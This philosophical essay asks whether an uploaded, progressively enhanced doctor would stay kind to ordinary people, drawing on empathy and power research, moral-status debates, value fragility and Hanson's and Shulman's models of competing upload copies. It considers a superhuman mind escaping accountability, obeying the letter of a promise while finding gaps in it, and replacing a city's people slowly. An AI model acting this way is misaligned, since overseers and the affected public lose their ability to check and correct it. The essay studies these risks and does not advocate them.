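The evidence on whether sympathy needs a body is partly encouraging. People paralysed from the neck down love their families, although their brains still receive hormones through the blood and signals from the heart and gut through some nerves. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. The participants recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone, but underestimated it when they saw an injury without the victim's reaction.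 The uploaded doctor would start with fifty years of memories of pain, so she should be better at judging it in others.

Removing her present pain might still make her less altruistic. In 2015 Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave people a fake painkiller, which reduced their pain because they believed in it. They also rated other people's pain lower. In 2022 Helena Hartmann and colleagues used a fake painkiller too, and let participants squeeze a handle to spare someone else electric shocks. The 45 people who thought they had taken a painkiller squeezed less hard than the 45 in the control group.

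This is the closest thing to an experiment on the doctor's step forty. The effect was modest and short-lived, and she would have decades of habit to rely on. But an upload doesn't need pain to protect her body, so a considerate laboratory would be inclined to switch the pain off permanently.

### Genes that affect more than one trait

Most gene variants associated with intelligence have tiny effects, and many are associated with other traits too. Researchers measure the overlap with a genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the variants' effects on one trait do not, on average, predict their effects on the other. In 2018 Jeanne Savage and colleagues analysed about 270,000 people and found that intelligence had a genetic correlation of roughly −0.4 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and 0.25 with autism.

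If parents use embryo selection to raise a child's genetic score for intelligence by 0.3 standard deviations, we should expect the genetic tendency towards autism to rise by about 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075 standard deviations, which nobody would notice. With gene editing that raised the score by five standard deviations, the expected rise would be 1.25 standard deviations, if the same relationship held that far out. That wouldn't make the child uncaring. Many autistic people find it hard to read faces but are very concerned when they learn that someone is suffering.

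Few large genetic databases include a serious measure of altruism, so good estimates of its genetic correlations with other traits are hard to find. Antisocial behavior tends to have a negative genetic correlation with years of education, which suggests that selecting for ability could slightly reduce antisocial behavior. But some of these correlations may not reflect shared biology. In 2022 Richard Border and colleagues showed that they can arise from how people choose partners. If educated people tend to marry law-abiding people, their children will inherit both sets of variants together, even if no single variant affects both traits. Editing only the variants for education would then not improve conduct.

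### Could engineers restore her kindness?

Suppose the uploaded doctor notices at step fifty that she has grown colder and wants her old concern back. Unlike any patient with Gage's injury, she has a stored copy from before step forty, so the laboratory can at least compare the two versions and find what changed.

Restoring the old settings may not be enough. By step fifty, the rest of her mind has adapted to the change, and the distress that once kept her at a bedside for an hour might overwhelm her now that she thinks much faster and can picture a thousand sick people at once. The engineers would have to find a level of distress that has the same effect on her changed mind. They could test many levels on copies of her, but each test would create someone who might suffer.

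Raising her altruism above its old level would be harder still, because no stored copy shows what the result should look like. Citalopram, for example, can make people more reluctant to cause harm. That is good in a person tempted to hurt someone for money, but a doctor with too much of this reluctance might be unable to operate or to order a quarantine. If engineers strengthened her response to frightened faces instead, she might do even more for the patient in front of her and less for children she will never see. Persson and Savulescu wanted research into biological moral enhancement, and these results are a reason to do it, but they don't yet offer a treatment.

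### C. S. Lewis and the conditioners

Engineers who learned to edit motives reliably would have the kind of power C. S. Lewis warned about in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), where he wrote that "each new power won by man is a power over man as well". He imagined a generation that could fix the values of everyone born after it, and called its few leaders the conditioners. Parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but Lewis thought that at their best they passed on a morality that bound them too. The conditioners would be bound by no morality and would choose, for their own purposes, what sort of conscience to give people. Lewis expected them to end up following whatever impulses they had left.

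The laboratory has this power over the doctor. By step one hundred she may have it over everybody else.

Carlsmith shares some of the worry but thinks Lewis defines tyranny too broadly. Lewis believed in an objective moral law, and argued that without one, any deliberate influence on other people's values is tyranny. That would make parents who teach their children to share tyrants. Carlsmith thinks people can draw better distinctions whether or not such a law exists. It matters whether the person consents, understands what will happen and is free to refuse. The method also matters. He is generally happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his brain.

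He also distinguishes between creating a person and altering one. Creating Bob, who loves joy, instead of Alice, who only wants paperclips, overrides nobody's wishes. Breaking into Alice's house while she sleeps and rewriting her mind overrides hers. Embryo selection looks like creating Bob, and editing the doctor looks like rewriting Alice. But a laboratory could also copy the doctor and edit only the copy before starting it. The engineers might say that they had created someone new, but the copy would wake up remembering the doctor's whole life and might reasonably say that they had rewritten her while she slept.

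If the doctor has become indifferent and refuses treatment, may her friends edit her anyway? Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children. A bystander can stop him only by shooting him with a dart that will make him permanently kind. Carlsmith thinks it would be permissible to shoot because the man is about to commit murder, not merely because his values differ from ours. The same reasoning wouldn't justify using the dart on a law-abiding woman who just likes stacking boxes of paperclips in her yard. Nor would it allow the doctor's friends to edit her just because she has stopped buying bed nets. They would have a much stronger case if she were about to let a city's patients die, though taking away her authority, if they still could, would be less invasive.

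Lewis also argued that people who can rewrite their own sense of duty can't use it to decide how to rewrite it, because they would be using it to judge itself. Carlsmith answers that somebody who loves joy can consider giving up that love and refuse, because the result would be a world with less joy. Gandhi refuses the pill for the same reason, but this reasoning would give an indifferent person an equally good reason to stay indifferent.

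Her consent also does less to justify an edit than it seems to when she has to rely on the engineers to tell her what the edit does. She might ask them to restore her concern for her patients, and the same update might also give her a sincere new loyalty to the company that owns the laboratory.

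## Would a far more capable person still care about ordinary people?

Even if the engineers never damaged the doctor's kindness, the doctor could come to care about so many beings, or such different ones, that a ward full of ordinary people would hardly matter. To the people on the ward, this would look much like indifference.

### Insects, babies and pigs

In online arguments about uploading in the early 2010s, some people compared ordinary humans to insects. One sceptic neither loved nor hated individual insects, because they seemed too far beneath human concern, and expected a vastly augmented mind to see humans the same way. The sceptic also thought that, for such a mind, living among us might be like being stuck at a party where every conversation is predictable. The doctor has already experienced that kind of boredom, listening to dull stories for thirty years, and it hasn't made her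 want the people who told them to suffer.

Others replied with the example of babies. A five-day-old baby is far less intelligent than any adult, yet adults don't want it to suffer. The person who raised this said they cared only mildly about babies in general, but much more when thinking about a particular one. The sceptic answered that evolution gave adults a special fondness for babies, yet many people still choose not to have any. Nothing similar would make an enhanced person fond of unenhanced adults. Babies also grow up, so a parent can expect an equal in twenty years, while the doctor's patients will stay as they are unless somebody enhances them too.

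A reply that fits the doctor better is that she was an ordinary person for fifty years, and any of her patients could in principle make the same change. Someone who remembered being an insect, and knew that other insects could change too, would probably think differently about stepping on one. The sceptic doubted that she would value her human memories much, since we remember almost nothing of infancy, and suspected that one human would look to her much like another, as supermarket bananas do to us. But some adults keep a childhood blanket they could easily replace. An upload can also store its memories in full, so forgetting seems avoidable. It is harder to say whether the memories would still move her, since people who grew up poor usually remember it well but aren't all generous to the poor.

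The sceptic also made an argument from probability, which works only if a mind's new values have nothing to do with its old ones. The argument was that a mind could value so many different things that it must be very unlikely to value any particular one, such as ordinary humans. If this reasoning held even when new values depend on old ones, it would be almost impossible for a woman of eighty to love the man she married at thirty.

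Many people who ignore insects also doubt that insects feel anything, but the doctor can't doubt that people do. Pigs are a closer and less comforting comparison. The doctor ate pork until step twenty, though she would never have claimed that pigs feel nothing, and plenty of people who know how much pigs suffer still eat bacon because they like it. If pigs suffer more because people want to eat them than because people think they are unintelligent, then the doctor's patients should worry less that she will look down on them than that she will want something they have, such as the city's electricity.

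### Could she come to matter more than her patients?

People who eat pigs often justify it by saying that humans matter more than pigs. This is a claim about moral status, which is how much a being counts morally in its own right. If enhancement gave the doctor a higher moral status than her patients, she could put herself first without being selfish or mistaken.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan doubted that it made sense to think enhancement could raise a person's moral status. He treated personhood as a threshold. Anyone who can reason about what to do, hold others to account and answer to them is a person, and all persons have the same status however well they reason. A brilliant surgeon has no stronger right to life than a hospital porter, and making the surgeon more intelligent would not change that.

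Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, accepts that people today have equal moral status but thinks there may be another threshold far above them. He compares moral status to a language school that sorts students into introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish. Small differences in ability don't change a student's class, but large ones do, and all of humanity might be in the intermediate class. Rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more. Since there seems to be no limit to how well a being could reason, Agar finds it unlikely that persons have the highest possible status, and he calls any beings above us "post-persons".

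Agar can't say what would set post-persons apart, and he argues that we should expect this. Someone who really understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of its proof. Likewise, anyone who really understood how post-persons reason could reason that way too, even if badly, and so would be a post-person. Agar therefore suggests that we defer to sincere enhanced beings on questions of status, much as he takes better mathematicians' word that 0.999… equals 1.

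Rocks, sheep and people make a short series in which each step adds a new ability, first to suffer and then to answer for what one does. Agar admits that his explanation of why we can't describe the next ability would work just as well if there were no such ability. Deferring to the doctor would also be riskier than deferring to a mathematician, who gains nothing if 0.999… equals 1, because the doctor would gain a great deal from discovering that she matters more than other people. She might sincerely report this and be wrong, like the people in Batson's experiment who decided that the moral thing was to give themselves the better task.

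### Monkeys and medical research

Agar assumes that post-persons would treat us exactly as we deserve, but fears that we would then deserve less protection than they would. His argument builds on McMahan's *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), which holds that even people aren't absolutely inviolable. In Agar's example, it would be acceptable to sacrifice a few workers at a nuclear plant to stop the reactor from destroying a town. If inviolability comes in degrees, post-persons could have more of it than we do. Saving some number of ordinary people might then justify killing one ordinary person but not one post-person.

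Emergencies like that are rare. Agar worries more about what he calls supreme opportunities, in which sacrificing someone would bring a large benefit. We don't allow lethal experiments on people, however useful the results might be, but we do allow them on rhesus monkeys for human benefit. People may have this protection because they can reason, in which case they would keep it. Or they may have it because nobody has a higher status, in which case they would lose it once the doctor was created. Agar finds the second explanation more likely because it fits how we treat everything below us. He also doubts that ordinary people would benefit much from the sacrifices. Monkeys may have helped researchers understand Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would treat a monkey for it ahead of a human patient.

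On this view, a patient whom the doctor used in an experiment would have no complaint against her, only against the people who had enhanced her.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, questions the comparison with monkeys because humans often mistreat monkeys, while Agar has assumed that post-persons never mistreat anyone. To learn how we would fare among post-persons, Agar should ask how monkeys would fare among humans who always treated them justly. Such humans might owe the monkeys a great deal of compensation, perhaps enough to leave them no worse off overall.

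Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be right even if ordinary people ended up worse off. He imagines an observer who must decide whether to add humans to a world of other animals. The animals will suffer as a result, but many of the humans will have rich lives, and it isn't clear that the observer should refuse. Post-persons might have even richer lives, and people who became post-persons would also gain.

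His first reply is the better one for the doctor's friends. Even if the second is correct, her patients could still have good reason to object, because it defends a world where they lose and someone else gains. Fabiano (2024) holds in *Persons vs. supra-persons and the undermining of individual interests* that people have reasons to avoid an outcome that makes their own lives worse, whatever it does for the total. Fabiano also notes that a rise in status doesn't make anyone behave better. On most accounts, humans have a higher status than other animals, yet we wrongly harm animals all the time.

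Another commentator, published alongside Douglas's *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (2012), is more hopeful. Morally enhanced beings wouldn't exploit us, since exploiting people is wrong, and they would presumably understand how attached we are to running our own lives. This seems right, but it assumes the enhancement was moral, which is what the doctor's patients most want to know. Most of her hundred steps made her more capable, and nobody has checked whether any of them made her morally better.

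Gray (2020), in *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer*, argues that radically enhanced people would have lower moral status than us, not higher. They will probably be able to control their moods and pain directly, which makes them less vulnerable than we are, and Gray thinks moral status should depend on vulnerability. If the doctor can end her own grief by choosing to, there is some reason to comfort a grieving patient first. But it seems wrong to conclude that the doctor's death would matter less, just as a calm man's death doesn't matter less than an anxious man's. An upload is also vulnerable in new ways, since whoever owns the computer can switch her off.

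Ordinary people could lose a great deal without losing any status. Gray uses card games to explain another of Buchanan's worries. Bridge players can leave out people who know only Go Fish, a children's game, because those people can't contribute to bridge, and can do so without thinking them inferior. Similarly, enhanced people might run a society too complicated for the rest of us to take part in, and make our decisions for us out of kindness. This makes the baby comparison look less reassuring, since most adults love and feed babies but don't let them vote.

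### Replacing people with happier ones

A far more capable person could count every being equally and still be bad for ordinary people. A comment on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* warns that kindness without a specific commitment to existing people can easily turn into some form of utilitarianism. The commenter claims that nearly every form would approve of using the atoms in our bodies for something else. Such a person might come to care more about new people they could create than about those who already exist.

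Adding up well-being could lead her to favor uploads over ordinary people. Suppose a city of one million people uses as much electricity as twenty million uploads would. Each resident's life is worth 50 on some scale of well-being, and each upload's would be worth 60. A doctor who simply compares the totals, 50 million and 1.2 billion, gives the electricity to the uploads. Even if she cared more about the residents, she would make the same decision unless she counted a resident's well-being more than 24 times as much as an upload's. If engineers then halved the electricity an upload needs, that figure would rise to 48.

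The essay's author replied that the reasoning is locally valid but misleading. Humanity would lose much of what it wants if this happened, but a mind whose kindness had grown along with its abilities probably wouldn't kill people for their atoms, because killing isn't kind to most people. A mind that valued pleasure itself might kill them and use their atoms to make hedonium, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible.

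The author relies on a distinction that population ethicists also make. In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we favor making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Someone who is kind in Narveson's sense asks how existing people are doing. She sees no reason to run twenty million new uploads, so she never adds up the well-being they would have. The doctor was probably kind in this way at step zero, since doctors treat the patients they have. But she may never have thought about the difference, and the arguments for adding up well-being have convinced many intelligent people. The commenter's "nearly every" is an exaggeration, because some utilitarians count only people who will exist whatever we do, but the simplest and best-known version of utilitarianism does count everyone.

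The reply also works better against a massacre than against slow replacement. The doctor could let family housing become expensive, make life as an upload attractive, and wait eighty years. The city's current residents would all die of old age after comfortable lives, without her killing anyone, and almost nobody would have been born to follow them. Many residents would still hate the idea, including some without children. Fabiano cites the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that people want humanity to continue long after their own deaths, and not only because they want descendants. A doctor who listened to her patients would learn this. If she still went ahead for the sake of the total, she would no longer be acting out of kindness towards them.

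### Would kind people agree once they had thought it through?

Patients might hope to avoid this by choosing an enhanced person who shares their values. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith (2024) asks how closely those values would have to match. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, so a powerful mind that lacked one part of it could create a worthless future. Yudkowsky's examples include a future without boredom, in which people repeat a single perfect experience forever, and one in which everybody lives in a pleasant illusion. Carlsmith says some of his friends would be content with futures like these. If they still were after careful reflection, by Yudkowsky's standard they would be little better than an AI that wants only paperclips.

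Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander to explain how decent people could end up with such different values. Alexander argues that all our moral systems developed around the same everyday cases. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that giving to charity is good and stealing from the poor is bad. But taken to extremes, utilitarianism might lead us to fill the universe with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have us sing praises forever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stones. Alexander compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then run to opposite suburbs.

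Carlsmith adds the case of classical and negative utilitarians, who often read the same blogs and think in the same style. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible. Negative utilitarians care only about preventing suffering, so an empty universe would satisfy their values. Both would sit up with a dying patient, so the doctor's friends could watch her on the ward for years without learning which kind of utilitarian she was.

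Many people expect that reflection would lead humans to similar values, which Carlsmith calls a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Humans have similar bodies and genes, and much of their upbringing is alike, but no one has shown that this is enough to make their values converge. Nor does Carlsmith assume that people's selfish wants are limited enough that someone who had secured everything for her family would use the rest of a galaxy's resources to help strangers.

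The harm a disagreement does depends on what happens at the extremes. Suppose that the doctor's ranking of possible futures correlates at 0.9 with her patients' ranking, and that both follow a bell curve. If she picks the best of a million futures by her own ranking, it should be about 4.9 standard deviations above average for her and 4.4 for them. Their own favourite would score about 4.9 for them, so they lose very little by letting her choose. For the result to be terrible, the correlation has to be much weaker among the strange futures that only a very powerful mind could bring about. If it falls to zero there, the patients can expect nothing better than a random arrangement of matter, which would almost certainly contain no people. Carlsmith says that anyone who believes in fragility still has to explain when and why the correlation would weaken this much.

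Carlsmith also argues that if small differences ruin everything, a person can't trust her friends with the future, or even herself next year, since she may have read a book or fallen in love by then. He doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many humans would make a much better future than a paperclip maximizer, and that much of the danger comes from imagining anyone with total power. A reader of the essay added that ordinary population growth keeps filling the world with people who don't share our values, yet it doesn't seem to make us worse off.

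That is reassuring as long as the newcomers have to live alongside everyone else. It also suggests that a rough match between the doctor's values and her patients' is enough if she cures their diseases and then leaves them alone, but that the match would need to be much closer if she meant to redesign everything.

### Impartiality, loyalty or a promise

Impartial benevolence led the doctor to buy bed nets, but it will also lead her to give up her own patients whenever she could do more good by helping other people. By the hundredth step of her augmentation, she will be very good at finding such opportunities.

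Loyalty would make her slower to do that. Fabiano discusses *The Human Prejudice*, an essay in which Bernard Williams imagines wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that this part of the universe would be better without us. Williams thought the only question left for a human would be which side to take. Most of us would take humanity's side without feeling we had to win the argument first. The doctor's answer is harder to predict, because she remembers being human but may have more in common with the aliens.

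The comment on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* compares an enhanced person's continuing to care about others with staying in love. Some couples remain devoted through decades in which both people change a lot, so growth and loyalty can go together. The commenter notes two differences: the enhanced person grows while those she cares about stay behind, and they can no longer be her intellectual partners. Parents of severely disabled adults manage something like this, as do people whose spouses have dementia, often for years. But they are devoted to one person they know very well, and nobody has shown that such devotion can extend to everyone in a city.

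At step zero, the doctor could promise never to kill or alter anyone without that person's agreement, however much good it might do. The promise could cover a whole city without requiring her to love or even like the people in it. Giving the residents extra weight stops protecting them once there are enough uploads on the other side, but the promise applies regardless of the numbers. She would still have to want to keep it after a hundred steps. One of the commenter's more desperate ideas is to persuade the enhanced mind that it will be rewarded or punished at the end, but that belief would be false, and a superhuman mind would have a very long time to discover this.

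Her patients would probably do best if she kept such a promise and used impartial kindness to decide everything it left open. They would need the kindness because no wording covers every case. A doctor who merely kept her word could still replace the city slowly, since that kills and alters nobody. If her friends added a clause against this, she could obey it and find another gap, whereas a kind doctor would understand what they had feared.

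A promise also protects only the people she made it to, and by step one hundred, many of the people in her power will have been born or started up as uploads long after she made it. While the twenty million uploads are only planned, she can keep her promise to the city without wronging anyone. But if another laboratory has already started them, they have lives to lose too, and there isn't enough electricity for both the city and the uploads.

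## What do power, copying and competition do to good motives?

If a rival laboratory has already started twenty million uploads, the doctor has to compete for the city's electricity as well as govern its residents. Even if no engineer alters her mind, holding power might gradually make her care less about other people, and competition might favour uploads who never cared much.

### Does power make people care less?

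In 2003 the psychologist Dacher Keltner and two colleagues proposed that power makes people go after what they want and worry less about what could go wrong, including what others will think of them. Keltner often illustrates this with an experiment that was never published in full. Researchers put three students in a room, gave one of them authority over the other two, and later brought in a plate of five cookies. The students in charge were more likely to take a second cookie, and they ate more messily.

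The wider evidence for the theory is mixed. *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power* (Wei and Jiao, 2025) combined 261 results from 154 papers. People who held more power tended to feel more powerful, and people who felt powerful pursued rewards more and held back less. But holding power also directly made people more restrained, possibly because officials usually have to answer for what they do. If so, the doctor could feel powerful without becoming cautious, since by step one hundred nobody can hold her to account.

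Adam Galinsky and colleagues claimed in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006) that power also makes people worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. They asked some people to remember having power over others, and some to remember the reverse. Everyone then drew a capital E on their own forehead. About 33% of the first group drew it so that it looked right to themselves and backwards to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the second.

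This finding has not held up well. FORRT's replication catalogue entry, *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, lists a large 2016 project that found no evidence that power affects perspective-taking. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead test in person and adapted it for online participants. Only their American online sample tended in the direction Galinsky predicted. Their overall odds ratio was 0.85, where 1 means no difference, with a plausible range from 0.55 to 1.33. The original percentages give an odds ratio of about 3.6, and an effect that large now looks very unlikely.

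*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results on helping, rather than perspective-taking, from 48 papers with 14,871 participants. Most of the experiments made people feel powerful for a few minutes, and on average this had no clear effect on how much they helped. People who felt powerful helped 0.75 standard deviations more when others could see what they did, but 0.37 less when nobody could. The plausible range for that decrease runs from 0.76 less to slightly more help.

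That pattern should worry the doctor's patients if it holds, since so much of what she does will go unseen, but the figures behind it are shaky. Four of the ten results for visible acts come from a thesis and a journal paper whose group sizes and proportions of women match exactly, so Zhu and colleagues may have counted two experiments twice. Five of the 13 results for unseen acts appear in their appendix as negative numbers with ranges that are mostly or entirely positive, such as −0.74 with a range from 0.32 to 1.15. Someone probably reversed the signs of these results and forgot to reverse the ranges. But if the negative signs are the mistake, the simple average of the 13 results changes from about −0.4 to about +0.1.

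Some researchers have found that power makes people more generous. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) looked only at acts that did nothing for the helper's status, and found that elevated power promoted them more than elevated status did.

The kind of power a person has may matter. Some psychologists distinguish social power, or power over others, from personal power, or freedom from others' influence. They had reported that personal power increases stereotyping and social power reduces it. In *Social and Personal Power*, they defend this result against a replication that found a weaker difference, arguing that the replication used an unreliable measure. The doctor gains both kinds of power, and if they are right, her patients have more reason to worry about her no longer needing them than about her authority over them.

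*Social class and prosociality* (2025) tested two theories, one of which was that poorer people help more because they depend on one another in a crisis. Richer people are in fact slightly more helpful, which counts against that theory. But even rich people need plumbers and police officers, so we can't infer what someone who needed nobody would do.

### Does a good character protect people?

These averages include all sorts of people, and power may affect the doctor differently if she is unusually good. In an experiment by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, published in 2012, power seemed to make people act more in line with their moral identity. Students wrote about either an ordinary day or a time when they had felt powerful. They then took up to ten points each from a shared pool, knowing that the more they took, the less would be left for others. Those who had written about an ordinary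 day took about 6.5 points, whether their moral identity was weak or strong. Among those who had written about power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and people with a strong one about 5.5.

In a 2015 study, Samuel Bendahan and colleagues made some people leaders in a game played for real money and let them decide how much they and their followers would earn. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing an option that left the group as a whole with less, and they did this more often when they had more followers and more options. In a second experiment, which followed leaders over time, this corruption was highest among those with both a lot of power and high testosterone. More honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

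Bendahan's experiments are closer to the doctor's situation, because the leaders controlled other people's money and made repeated decisions, whereas DeCelles's students only remembered having power. On that evidence, the doctor would start out as a better ruler than most people but still get worse. However, the leaders controlled only a few francs and had three followers, which is far less power than ruling a city, and nobody has run such a game for ten years. The hormone result also matters for uploads, because engineers would have to choose the doctor's testosterone level.

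### The honest revolutionary

In a 2008 post called *Why Does Power Corrupt?*, Yudkowsky suggested how power could corrupt people who mean well. Among our ancestors, a chief who used his position to take several wives and feed his own children first would have left more descendants. But he would have won little support by announcing that plan beforehand, and people are imperfect liars. A man who sincerely believed that the old chief was corrupt, and that he himself would rule for everybody's good, would have been more convincing. Once in charge, he would enjoy the power and come to believe that his hard work for the tribe entitled him to a little extra.

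The young revolutionary in this story could pass any lie detector because he has no secret plan. The doctor at step zero could pass too, even if she would react to power in the same way, because she has never had enough power to find out how she would react.

Yudkowsky noticed a small version of the reaction in himself. After a reporter wrote an unfair article about him, he wrote his own account and realised he could make the reporter look as bad as he liked without anyone stopping him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure. He recognised the reaction and sat still for a few minutes until it passed. He concluded that people can resist the temptation. One reader replied that people who know about a temptation like to collect stories of having resisted it, and that a chief might have resisted dozens of times before he gave in.

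Unlike any past ruler, the doctor could use her self-awareness to look for this reaction and remove it before governments began leaving decisions to her. She would have to look early, because once she had come to enjoy power, she might see exactly why she felt entitled to the city's best computers and still feel entitled to them.

Self-knowledge also wouldn't help a ruler whose advisers are too afraid to disagree. A commenter on *seq rerun why does power corrupt*, a later discussion of the post, points out that rulers act on random ideas because the people around them say the ideas are good. Such a ruler may still have all his good intentions. The doctor could end up in the same position without flatterers, because by step one hundred even her bravest and most honest colleagues couldn't follow her plans well enough to object.

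Yudkowsky drew a cautious lesson from his own success. He thought someone who had overcome the temptation should look for ways to avoid holding unchecked power rather than conclude that she would make a safe tyrant. He admired George Washington for refusing a crown rather than for how well he governed.

### Getting along with equals

Yudkowsky admitted that hunter-gatherers seldom have powerful chiefs, which is a serious problem for his story. In reports collected by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, small bands mock men who try to dominate them, ignore their orders, move away from them and occasionally kill them. If our ancestors did the same, few men would have had the chance to abuse power, so there would have been less selection for abusing it. But that isn't much comfort, since it suggests that people in small bands treated one another fairly well partly because any three of them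 could overpower a fourth.

*3. Uploading* argues that uploads would be dangerous for this reason. It says that having human desires doesn't make people care about the desires of others, which is why we needed to invent locks. Laws and police keep people of ordinary ability in order, but they wouldn't work on someone who could outthink every detective. Even a very moral person might become an autocrat who micromanaged everyone's life. A virtual palace wouldn't satisfy such a person, because people also want to be safe, to be admired and to see others do things properly. Dictators rarely retire, partly because they have too many enemies to do so safely.

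Near-equality can restrain even a completely selfish person. Suppose she could seize her neighbours' food, which is worth 10 to her, but would lose 30 if they joined forces and beat her. If their chance of winning is *p*, her expected gain is 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 25%. Among equals *p* is high, so she leaves the food alone. She takes it once she is capable enough to bring *p* below 25%.

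If the neighbours would lose 20, and she cares about their losses at least half as much as her own gains, taking the food is no longer worth it even when *p* is zero. So kind and selfish people behave alike among equals, and we can tell them apart only when they become more powerful than the people around them. The doctor has spent fifty years among people who could sack her, sue her or stop inviting her to dinner.

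The essay's standard for trustworthiness, a mind with no self-interest at all, is too high. The doctor's patients could tolerate a ruler who liked praise and comfort as long as she left them their homes and freedom. Large differences in ability don't always lead to abuse either, since most nurses look after people with severe dementia well. But we still inspect nursing homes, and the inspectors are as capable as the nurses.

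The essay's solution is to put an even smarter AI, without selfish desires, in charge of a legal system for uploads. It therefore argues that people who want to use uploading to avoid the problem of aligning AI have the order backwards. A reader replied that an uploaded human might be easier to edit and monitor than an unfamiliar AI would be to align, but admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on someone. Both proposals add outside control rather than relying on the upload's good character alone.

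### When people can copy themselves

Copying could make a population of uploads less altruistic even if no individual upload became less so.

Hanson argues that if parents pass on their values, people who want many children should become more common. He cites the Hutterites, a religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century. But human generations are so long that the world usually changes before this process gets very far. Uploads wouldn't have to raise or train their copies, who could start work at once. The population could grow as fast as factories could build computers, and evolution would again keep up with changes in the world.

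His example is a contract lawyer who can run on $10 a day when lawyers earn $500, and who thinks a life on $20 is better than no life. She will keep agreeing to be copied, borrowing money for the hardware if necessary, until competition among the copies has pushed lawyers' pay down to about $20. Lawyers who won't work for that have to leave the profession, and a large share of those who remain are her copies, so hard lives become common without anyone having to persuade the other lawyers to accept them.

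Hanson expected this to favour people who value life even when it is hard, and who see the death of a recent copy as no worse than forgetting a party. Investors would speed up the selection by lending to candidates with extreme and pliable values. In the long run, the winners would be those whose values led their lineage, meaning all the copies of one original, to earn the most and reinvest it. They would give up whatever didn't help with that, such as the doctor's bed nets. Hanson did not predict that cruelty would win, or that uploads would copy themselves as fast as possible, since reckless copiers would go broke.

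Suppose, as a simplified case, that 1% of uploads are selfish and that they multiply 10% faster than the altruists in each round of copying. After *n* rounds, the ratio of selfish uploads to altruists is (1/99) × 1.1^*n*.

| Rounds of copying | Selfish share of the population |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 25 | 10% |
| 48 | 49.5% |
| 49 | 52% |
| 75 | 93% |
| 100 | 99% |

The selfish are a majority after 49 rounds, or about four years if a round takes a month, though no upload's motives have changed. Protections against drift within one mind would not prevent this, so the doctor could keep all her concern for others and still end up in a tiny minority.

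Reducing the advantage of selfish uploads delays their takeover much longer than screening out selfish people at the start. If one upload in a million is selfish at the start, instead of 1%, selfish uploads become the majority after 145 rounds instead of 49. If they start at 1% but multiply only 1% faster than the others, they need 462 rounds.

The 10% figure is invented, and selfish people may have no such advantage. Lenders and customers like to deal with people they can trust, and Hanson suggested that lenders might refuse loans to anyone whose copy had deliberately defaulted. But a selfish lineage that saw the value of a good reputation would earn one too, and still wouldn't spend anything on bed nets.

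### All work and no fun

In his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom asked whether competition might eliminate most of what makes life worth living. He suggested that people make music, tell jokes and dance partly because these things once showed others how healthy and clever they were. If an employer can test an upload's abilities directly, the upload has less to gain from being funny. He imagined competition favouring uploads who did nothing but work. He also imagined uploads replacing parts of their minds with more efficient standard components until nobody was conscious any more.

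Some people might give up fun without being forced to. In an online discussion of the essay, one participant said that turning himself into an all-work-and-no-fun mind might be among the first things he would do after uploading. Michael Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, replied that nobody should consider modifying himself with so little idea of the basic issues. He added that if uploads could solve the problem of competition, being less efficient would only mean that things took longer, and he asked what the hurry was.

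Wilson also thought that removing a person's subjective experience would break their empathy. They could still calculate what another mind was going through, but would have lost the link between other people's feelings and their own. He was speculating, and it is far from clear that anyone could remove experience and leave a person who could still function. If he was right, though, the most efficient version of the doctor could be one who recognized a patient's terror but felt nothing about it.

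Competition also affects how carefully people enhance themselves. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a world in which a small increase in productivity lets a group of uploads expand enormously, while falling behind can leave it unable to pay for its computers. If a change to the software raised output but risked insanity or altered values, competition could force nearly everyone to adopt it. The doctor would normally want months to study a step that had a one-in-five chance of making her indifferent to strangers, but she might have only a weekend if a rival were about to take the same step.

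### A hundred million copies of one doctor

Shulman writes mainly about cooperation among copies. He argues that the most successful uploads might belong to groups of related copies, which he calls superorganisms, whose members are willing to be deleted for the good of the group. A worker could save her mind when she was rested and sharp, then start a new copy from it for each short job. Each copy would work for less than an hour before being deleted and replaced by the next. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold, but only if the copies accepted deletion, because copies who cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape.

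Some people might really not mind being deleted. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives. A soldier who would die for her country might also accept deletion if she knew another copy would continue her life. The doctor might accept it for the sake of her patients.

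Hanson had expected a member of a million-copy family to try hard to differ from the rest, including in its values. Superorganisms could prevent this by deleting copies before they diverged. One carefully tested version of the doctor could staff every clinic, court and police station in the world, and the staff would never become tired, bitter or corrupt, because each copy would be deleted within a few hours.

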